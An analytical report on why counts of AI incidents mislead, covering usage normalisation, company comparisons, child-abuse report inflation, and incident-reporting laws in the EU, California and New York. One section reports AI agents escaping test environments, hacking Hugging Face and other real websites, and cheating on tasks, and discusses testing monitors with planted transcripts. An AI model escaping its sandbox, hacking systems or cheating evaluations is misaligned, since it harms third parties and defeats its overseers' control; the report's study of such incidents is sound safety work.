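The driverless car example shows how to test for this problem. Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 91% in that case and assumed that the crash counts were accurate to within about 10%, despite the looser reporting rules from June 2025. If the crash rate had stayed at its 2024 level, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025, but companies reported 1,021. To explain the whole fall, the new rules would have had to remove about 740 reports in little more than half a year, which is most of the reports expected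 for those months. The rules therefore probably explain only part of the fall.

### Comparing incidents with usage

A conclusion can still hold under a changing bias if the bias works against it. If publicity and better detection are pushing the recorded harm rate up but it still falls, the true rate has probably fallen further. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, uses this reasoning to examine whether advanced AI is becoming safer per use.

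One paper compares an index of incidents with an index of usage, each set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines users, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%.

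Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series in turn and then each pair. It fell in 44 of 45 versions, and they attribute the exception partly to missing data for 2023. This shows that no single source accounts for the result, but all the sources could still share a bias. The result would disappear if the overall recording probability had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level.

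A fall that large is plausible for some of the sources. Cases in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, but a database that depends on journalists and a few volunteers could hardly have grown 25-fold even if harms had. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of publicity in this database, which would make AI's improvement look bigger than it is. The ratio still falls by 69% when the database is excluded, but lawsuits have a similar weakness because courts and lawyers cannot expand as fast as AI use.

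The company figures should be biased the other way. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and their figures also include prevented harms. Trout and colleagues argue that the true fall is therefore larger than the measured one. They are right if detection improved over the period. But including prevented harms supports their argument only if the share of such harms grew, because setting each series to 1 at the start cancels inflation by a constant factor.

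A company's decisions can also dominate the data. When OpenAI ended a feature that made shared chats discoverable, it removed the links in bulk. Those removals made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024, so Trout and colleagues excluded them.

The study's most useful comparison is the only one that takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The combined index fell by an average of 56% a year. Automated moderation can keep pace with usage in a way that newspapers and courts cannot, so much of the larger fall may reflect harms that nobody recorded. OpenAI's figures could also understate the improvement if its detection got better, but the company does not publish how its detection rate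 has changed.

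## Can incident counts be used to compare AI companies?

*Whose Risks Count?* comes closest to ranking AI companies by incident count. It merged records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It then selected 1,901 that involved companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to compare incidents with the risks that companies describe to investors. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the selected incidents.

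The sample of 1,901 companies excludes OpenAI because it covers only SEC-registered companies. But the study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, which owns Google. TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next most incidents among companies outside the sample. The researchers mention this order only as a limitation of their sample, not as a ranking of safety.

### Why Alphabet and OpenAI come first

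Heavy use alone could put OpenAI near the top of a ranking by incident count. ChatGPT had roughly 65% of the chatbot market in 2025. If every chatbot were equally harmful and its incidents were equally likely to make the news, OpenAI would still have almost twice as many chatbot incidents as all its competitors combined.

Alphabet's incidents span a longer period and more kinds of product. The study counts an incident against a company if any brand or subsidiary it owned at the time provided or operated the system. Alphabet's total therefore includes a reply in which the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The same rule would include incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis. Nobody can turn such a total into a harm rate, because searches, conversations and miles have no common unit.

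Incidents are also easier to trace to famous companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 3,828 involve malicious use, such as scams, and in 1,706 of those (45%) the organisation behind the AI system could not be identified. That is more than the roughly 1,440 incidents attributed to the five leading companies in the main sample. A fake video with Sora's watermark is less likely to end up in the unidentified group than one from an obscure app.

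Companies that sell directly to the public have a further disadvantage. The study attributes an incident to whoever provided or operated the product, and leaves out the supplier of any model inside it. If a shop builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the incident counts against the shop. When the researchers included suppliers, they gained only 53 incidents involving SEC-registered companies. The effect may be larger than this figure suggests, since a news story about the shop's chatbot may not mention whose model it runs on.

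Some incidents are recorded because outsiders could test the product. One of Microsoft's comes from a 2018 study that ran photographs of professional basketball players through the company's face-analysis software, which interpreted black players as having more negative emotions than white players. The fault is real, but it would have been much harder for outsiders to find in similar software that a company used only internally.

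OpenAI's products may also do more harm per use than others. For chatbots, that would mean OpenAI caused more than 65% of all harms in 2025, because it had 65% of all use. Its share of *recorded* harms could easily exceed 65% for the other reasons, so the ranking is very weak evidence about whether its products do more harm per use.

### Incidents in company filings

Filings with the SEC could in principle provide a list of incidents that doesn't depend on journalists. Companies must tell investors about important risks, and misleading statements can make them liable. However, the filings rarely mention particular incidents. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, the companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla found 4 of 307 incidents (1.3%) in company filings.

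Filings more often warn about a general type of risk, and companies differ greatly in how early they do so. The study found 92 incidents from 2016 to 2019 in which an AI system failed, made an error or came under attack. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in 36 of these cases, all involving Tesla, which had warned investors about crashes with its driver assistance. Anyone relying on filings to find such failures would have concluded that only Tesla had them.

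Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. The researchers suggest this may be because a single incident matters little to investors in such a large company. A small company might have to disclose the same harm. If so, a count based on filings would be biased against small companies, while the news-based databases are biased against large ones.

### Threat reports

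AI companies also publish reports about people who misuse their products, such as OpenAI's account of the Iranian operatives who placed fabricated news stories. These reports include cases that would never reach a public database.

But each company sees only its own platform. If the operatives had written their articles with ChatGPT and translated them with a competitor's chatbot, each company would have had only part of the evidence. Both might report the campaign, which would then count twice, or neither might recognise it. A user banned by one company can also open an account with another.

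The number of banned accounts depends on how hard a company looks for them. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 accounts run by scammers. One has a large team of investigators and bans 300 of the accounts, while the other has a small team and bans 50. The first company's report looks six times as alarming, although the first company has 700 scam accounts left and the second has 950.

### Incidents involving companies' own agents

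In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The companies and several outside groups then searched for similar cases, in different places and with different methods.

By the end of July, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected. A competitor with a more careful partner might have had none, even if its models would have behaved just as badly.

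OpenAI and outside experts went back through logs from earlier in the year, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech, an Israeli technology news site. A search like this makes months of old cases public within a few weeks, which can look like a sudden crisis.

Letting outsiders test a model can add to a company's public incident count. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers further cases found by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, and by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The Institute published its own incident report, which is now one of four sources for entry 1633 in the AI Incident Database.

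Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers, without help from OpenAI, had traced its agents to 12 more websites. They could do this because some of the sites keep public records. The agents had made close to 30 edits on one of them, a wiki built by a chemistry teacher. Agents that visited only private sites would have left nothing for these researchers to find.

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to unnamed sources cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. These included failed attempts to get around restrictions, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The counts of four cases and tens of thousands therefore differ mostly because they define an incident differently.

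A company's incident count also depends on how many tests it runs. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in an experiment where it couldn't complete the task any other way. With the same model, a company that ran this experiment 700,000 times would record about 10,500 escape attempts, and one that ran it 7,000 times would record about 105.

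In October, Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This sensible precaution will also reduce the number of future incidents on real websites, even if the models' tendency to cause them stays the same.

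The choice of unit can also change the comparison. According to Mills, hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which also compromised accounts at four other companies. It could count as one incident, five or several hundred. Anthropic says that each of its cybersecurity incidents involved a single copy of Claude. But one of its models attacked one company's website in four separate runs, which could count as one incident or four.

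*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from the evaluation organisation METR, shows how easily openness can make a company look dangerous. For the list, an AI agent searched public documents for incidents described in enough detail to include. It found 24, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.

Ranking the companies by these counts would make Anthropic look seven times as bad as OpenAI, when the difference could quite plausibly come from how often each company describes individual cases. OpenAI's cases all come from a single blog post, and a company that published only percentages would have added none to the list.

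### A million reports from one company's scan

The clearest example of a large count produced by searching comes from child protection. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material they become aware of. Companies can mark a report as related to generative AI.

These reports seemed to increase sharply in 2025. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) reported that the total for the first half of the year had risen 64-fold, from 6,835 to 440,419. NCMEC called the increase alarming and did not break it down by company.

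Most of the reports came from Amazon, which was scanning public web data for known abuse material before using the data to train its models. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The form had one box for everything to do with generative AI, so a report of an old photograph in training data looked the same as a report of a new AI-generated image. The New York Times had reported that Amazon filed 380,000 AI-related reports in those six months and that OpenAI was second with 75,000. Readers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Amazon's AI products were five times as likely as OpenAI's to produce abuse images.

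Most of the files Amazon reported as child sex abuse material were not abuse material. Amazon (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that it had filed 1,098,047 of these reports in 2025. When people checked them, they confirmed only 4,376, and Amazon retracted the rest. An Amazon spokesperson had already acknowledged that the company deliberately set its software to flag too much (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026).

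The software's error rate was still tiny. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, and even if the total was only 2 billion, the software wrongly flagged about one in 1,800. But genuine cases were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them by 250 to 1.

Amazon's unit for AI services had filed 30,759 reports in 2024, so its increase accounts for about three-quarters of the rise from 67,000 to the 1.5 million that NCMEC first published for 2025. The growth rate depends on how an analyst treats Amazon:

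| AI-related reports | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, as first published | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22-fold |
| Without Amazon's scan in 2025 only | 67,000 | 400,000 | 6-fold |
| Without Amazon's scan in either year | 36,000 | 400,000 | 11-fold |

The last row is the fairest comparison if Amazon marked all its 2024 reports as AI-related. Anyone who uses the current version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* will probably make the comparison in the middle row, because NCMEC has lowered the 2025 figure to "more than 400,000" but still gives 67,000 for 2024.

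Even the remaining 400,000 reports are not a count of AI-generated images. More than 200,000 lack enough information to show how AI was involved. Another 145,000 concern people who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an abuse file, and about 7,000 concern people who generated or possessed AI-made material.

The same system also misses a lot of AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in files had labelled just over 11,000. A company that labels these files carefully will appear to have a bigger problem than one that leaves them unlabelled.

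Some of the growth is probably real. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is nearly three times as many per month, though more searching could also have contributed to the increase.

Amazon says it has added filters for 2026 that substantially reduce false alarms, so its count should fall sharply. An analyst who compared the new total with the original 1.5 million could wrongly report a steep decline in AI-related abuse.

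### The penalty for disclosure

A company that signs its AI's work, keeps logs and publishes what it finds will have a higher count than an equally harmful company that does none of this. Companies could therefore lower their counts without making their products safer. Anthropic, for example, could reduce the number of software flaws attributed to Claude Code by removing the tool's signature from commits. Companies could also scan fewer transcripts or stop inviting outside testers.

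Disclosure can also attract investigators. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. A company that had similar incidents but never looked for them would have given the Commission less reason to act.

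In April 2026, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry into eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, that had together filed 81% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025. He accused them of sending reports too poor to help the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also names 12 companies whose reports often lacked basic information, but the list covers only companies that filed at least 100 reports. Only about 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report did so in 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but a company that didn't look for anything to report could not appear on the list.

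However, the inquiry was about the quality of the reports, and it seems to have worked. NCMEC later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. Asking companies for better reports does not necessarily discourage them from filing.

Disclosure may also earn trust. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. The finding is about warnings given in advance, so it doesn't show that investors forgive a company for revealing an incident nobody knew about. The study also cites evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. If openness makes companies safer, it may be worthwhile even if a temporarily higher incident count embarrasses them.

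Taking the bias too seriously is also a danger, because any company with a bad record can claim that it only looks worse. Amazon can support this claim with the results of its review, but it was partly responsible for the confusion. Pfefferkorn argues that a few sentences from Amazon at the start would have prevented months of misunderstanding. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes a statement in which Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them. But NCMEC said it learned only in January 2026 how many might be false alarms.

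The claim is less convincing for the agent incidents. In the Reuters report carried by CTech, one source, Chiodo, was particularly concerned by signs that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed the incidents as they happened. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later admitted the incidents went further than first disclosed. Thorough searching explains why the public knows about these cases, but it wouldn't excuse a company for missing them at the time.

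Anthropic also judged that its models were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody instructs them to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be true, but the company has an interest in reaching that conclusion. Its scan covered 481 million transcripts, but outsiders also need to know what share of bad cases it would have caught.

### What a fair comparison needs

The best way to compare companies is for an independent evaluator to give their models the same tasks, with the same tools and restrictions, and apply the same definition of an incident. METR does some of this when it tests models that companies share with it, and it found more than 100 solutions it considered cheating. But its public list includes only the most interesting cases from a quick review, so readers can't use it to rank the companies.

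Common behaviour is fairly easy to compare in this way. A tester needs about 7,700 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one misbehaves in 1.5% of runs and the other in 1%. Comparing rare behaviour is much harder because it takes far more runs. If one model causes an incident in 1 run out of 100,000 and the other in 2 out of 100,000, the tester needs about 2.4 million runs of each.

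For rare harms, an auditor would therefore have to use the companies' own logs and choose a sensible unit of exposure. If all four of Anthropic's internet cases were among the 141,000 test runs it had reviewed by July, the rate was about 1 in 35,000 runs. Using all 481 million transcripts as the denominator gives a rate of about 1 in 120 million. The smaller denominator is more informative, because most of the transcripts probably came from situations where this failure could not occur. Hours of work may be a better unit than runs, because a long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a short one.

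The auditor would also need to measure how well each company's monitoring works, for example by planting known harmful transcripts in its logs. Suppose two companies have the same number of similar conversations. The first finds 400 harmful ones, and its monitoring catches 80 of 100 planted transcripts. The second finds 150, and its monitoring catches 20 of 100. The corrected totals are 400 / 0.8 = 500 and 150 / 0.2 = 750, so the company with the lower count has the worse record. The planted transcripts must resemble real cases, and the companies must not know which transcripts are planted. Otherwise a company could tune its monitoring to catch the planted transcripts but not the real cases.

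## How could biased counts mislead law and public policy?

Lawmakers learn about AI harms from much the same records as everyone else. They may therefore regulate the harms that get recorded and neglect the rest, mistake better reporting for growing danger, or treat an absence of reports as evidence of safety. A law can also shift harm to systems that nobody can trace, which lowers the count and makes the law look successful.

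### Visible harms first

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and similar cases had become public, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over these incidents and notes that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Acting was reasonable, since an agent that can hack one company can hack others. But most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the AI companies, and the alarm depended on which incidents had become public.

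The EU offers a clearer contrast, because a single law sped up action on one kind of harm and delayed it on another. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes the EU's July amendments to its AI Act. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They also postpone the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, by 16 months to December 2027. Sexual deepfakes are prominent in the public incident databases, while unfair rejections for jobs and loans rarely appear there.

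This doesn't prove that biased counts drove the decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. A ban on "nudifier" apps is also simpler to apply than full rules for hiring software, and easy to defend on its merits. Still, a legislature that judged urgency by recorded cases would also have put the ban first, whatever the true numbers were.

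### Who must report what

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that make some AI companies report harms to the government. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the list. The duties differ a lot:

| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Who must report | Trigger | Required link to AI | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not in practice | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Established or reasonably likely | No duty to publish reports |
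| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Direct or indirect | No duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Usually, the model or its theft led to death or injury | Anonymised totals, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Usually, the model or its theft led to death or injury | Reports are exempt from public records law |

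The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The provider doesn't need proof that its system caused the incident, because "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" is enough.

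The July amendments did not postpone Article 73's reporting duty by name, but they postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty applies to hardly anyone. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 as the start of the duty for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

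Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies, and most providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's reporting deadlines are 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harms.

California and New York define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and 72 hours in New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The typical incident is a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it. The California Legislature's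 *SB 53* also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The final version of New York's law, signed in March, adopted some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What the duties change

All four duties mainly affect the disclosure and capture filters. A company that knows about a qualifying harm must report it to a government office, even if no journalist covers it. The July amendments should also reduce duplicates in Europe, because a company that builds both a high-risk system and the model inside it will generally report to the EU's AI Office instead of to separate national authorities.

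Article 55 does more than the others to help attribute harms and preserve records. Providers must track and document relevant information, and under the code they keep it for at least five years and analyse the root cause of each incident. Article 73 makes attribution easier by requiring only a likely cause.

California and New York count a much narrower range of incidents than any public database does. One category that qualifies is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which in New York means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not meet the 50-person threshold because each would be a separate incident.

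These duties do little to improve detection, because companies can report only the harms they have noticed. The July amendments give companies a broader legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but as Orrick points out, they don't require anyone to look for it.

Confidentiality also means that officials and the public will have different counts. A researcher who uses the AI Incident Database in 2027 won't find an incident reported confidentially in New York unless the press also covers it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials in other states, but not independent researchers.

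### When a new duty looks like a new danger

Once companies have to report harms, the number of reports will rise even if the amount of harm stays the same. The EU's exemption for older systems could spread this rise over many years.

In an invented example, high-risk systems in the EU cause 1,000 serious incidents every year, and news-based databases record 50 of them. In its first year, the new reporting duty covers only a fifth of the systems, because the rest are old. If providers report half of the incidents they are supposed to, the authorities receive 100 reports. As companies replace their old systems, coverage rises to four-fifths and the authorities receive 400. That is four times the first year's total and eight times the earlier press count, even though the number of incidents has not changed.

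Reports can increase while harm falls. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study by Kesari of American laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices. A state that judged its law by the number of breach reports could have concluded that the problem was getting worse.

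Regulators could avoid this error by publishing how many systems are covered each year and calculating trends only for those covered in every year. They also need a data source that the new duty doesn't affect, like the consumer complaints in Kesari's study.

### When silence looks like safety

California's law had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in. This was probably because nobody died or was injured. In the EU, the code for Article 55 lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days, so the same event could plausibly have qualified there.

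From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports with anonymised totals, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). If the first total is zero, people could easily read it as evidence that 2026 was safe, even though the total would omit one of that year's most prominent AI incidents.

So far nobody seems to have made that mistake, because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and the governor responded to it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, so the gap may close. If the same incident had happened at a less open company, there might have been no report or news story.

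Data breach laws show how a lack of reports can mislead. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, since a thief can't read the data without the key. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%, which shows that the unreported thefts had been harming people.

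Vague rules can have the same effect. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers responded to unclear rules on which defect documents to hand over by denying that the defects existed or were related to safety. One carmaker later recalled its vehicles for the problems it had denied.

### Marks on AI content

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to content whether or not it harms anyone. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* explains that newer systems had to comply from their first day. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them, which had no grace period.

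Of the six filters, Article 50 helps only with attribution. The mark it requires must reveal that the content is artificial, but it doesn't have to name the system. Whether the public benefits depends on who can use the detectors. Article 50 applies regardless of harm, so it doesn't require a report or proof of a causal link.

If the rule works, investigators will identify more AI-generated fakes in 2027 even if people make no more of them. The increase will be largest for providers that previously marked nothing and now comply.

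### Harm that moves out of sight

People who want to deceive others have a reason to avoid tools that mark their output. They can switch to an open-weight model and remove any software that adds a mark. The AI Act's duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and any law is hard to enforce against an anonymous user.

In a hypothetical example, people make 8,000 harmful fakes each month with tools that mark their output and 2,000 with tools that don't. Investigators trace 60% of the marked fakes and 5% of the unmarked ones, so they record 4,900. Stricter enforcement then persuades the makers of 5,000 marked fakes to switch to unmarked tools. Investigators now record 1,800 marked fakes and 350 unmarked ones, or 2,150 in all. The recorded number has fallen by 56%, although people still make 10,000 fakes a month.

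Regulators could detect such a shift by randomly sampling fakes on social media, marked or unmarked, and tracking the total over time. Without a sample, they might credit the rule with a success it didn't have, or put even more pressure on the compliant companies because they see only those companies' fakes.

The compute thresholds in the frontier laws also limit which developers must report. A developer that matches a frontier model's abilities using fewer than 10^26 operations has no duty to report in California or New York, however dangerous its model is. An open-weight developer above the threshold must report but may never learn what people do with its model.

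### Designs for a better record

Two proposals address some of these weaknesses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. Every channel would meet the same minimum requirements, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power, to work out which reporting designs suit which purposes.

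The strongest part of both proposals is the case for a second source of reports. Dixon and Frase found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had led to missing incidents and data that nobody could compare. Wei and Heim give a more encouraging example from aviation, where one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Similar overlap between sources could also support a capture-recapture estimate of AI harms, provided that a report to one source doesn't prompt a report to another.

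California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, which is a useful but probably limited check on the companies. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If people behave the same way with AI, most of the evidence will be in companies' complaint files.

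Near misses could supply much more data than harms do. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments consider collecting near misses, usually through voluntary systems that don't punish people for reporting. Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as an event in which someone experienced harm, which excludes near misses. The EU's code falls between these two approaches, calling for data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident.

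People are also more willing to report if they won't lose their jobs for it. Since 1975, American aviation workers have sent more than 2 million reports to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. But protection alone isn't enough. NASA runs a similar system for railways, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

Whistleblower protections are weak in the California and New York AI laws. Late amendments to California's law narrowed the group of workers it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). New York's legislators removed the whistleblower protections from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

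The biggest omission from both proposals is exposure, meaning how much AI systems are used. It is not among the seven design choices that Wei and Heim discuss. Dixon and Frase leave it out of their main recommendations, although they do recommend exploring automated data collection, which could provide it. New York's law omits it too. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a report there must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If developers also had to state each year how many conversations or hours of agent work their models had handled, officials could calculate incident rates.

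Neither proposal makes random audits a central recommendation. Wei and Heim treat an audit as something that may follow a report, and the agency Dixon and Frase propose would also start from a known incident. Such investigations can explain what went wrong, but to find harms that nobody reported, an auditor has to check a random sample of a system's uses. New York's original bill required outside audits, but only of whether companies were following the law, and neither state kept an audit requirement in the end.

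### What better records cost

A company can only audit conversations it has kept. The people most at risk, such as those who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, may also have the most to lose if the logs leak. Under the EU's code, the root cause analysis of an incident includes the inputs that led to it, so a user's private messages could end up in a government file. Checking for discrimination also intrudes on privacy, because a lender can't tell whether its model treats ethnic groups differently without knowing or guessing its customers' ethnicity. The AI Act therefore allows this use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary. An auditor could reduce the intrusion by reading a small random sample with the names removed.

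Paperwork is a greater burden for small developers than for large ones. New York imposes its most demanding duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, but Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. This is sensible because few small companies can afford to train a frontier model. Exempting smaller developers from incident reporting too would reduce their paperwork, but it would make large companies look worse by comparison, because only their harms would be on record.

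Officials can also receive more reports than they can read. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI systems caused 1,000 reportable harms a year, there could be 300,000 near misses. Reading those reports at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for about 30 full-time staff. Officials could instead accept totals for common near misses and read a random sample of the individual reports, while still investigating every death.

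### Acting on a lower bound

Governments don't always need to know how many harms are missing. A few confirmed cases can be enough to justify action, if the harm is grave and the remedy is cheap:

minimum benefit = confirmed harms × share prevented × cost of each harm

Suppose there are 100 confirmed cases of some harm a year, each costing society €50,000, and a safeguard would prevent half of them. The benefit is at least €2.5 million a year. If the safeguard costs €2 million, it is worthwhile even if it prevents none of the unrecorded cases.

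EU lawmakers justify their new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material by the gravity of the abuse and the spread of the technology, without estimating the number of images. The case for a ban would be just as strong if there were ten times as many such images as NCMEC's staff have identified, and hardly weaker if a tenth of the identifications were wrong.

This argument requires that someone has checked the cases, since a list full of duplicates and false attributions isn't a lower bound. It also works best when the cost of the remedy doesn't depend on the number of cases. If a company must have a person review every dangerous conversation, and there are 20 times as many as were recorded, the bill will be far larger than expected.

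A lower bound doesn't show which harm should get prevention funding first, since the harm with fewer recorded cases may be more common. A low count is never enough to justify relaxing a rule, because any number of harms may have gone unrecorded.
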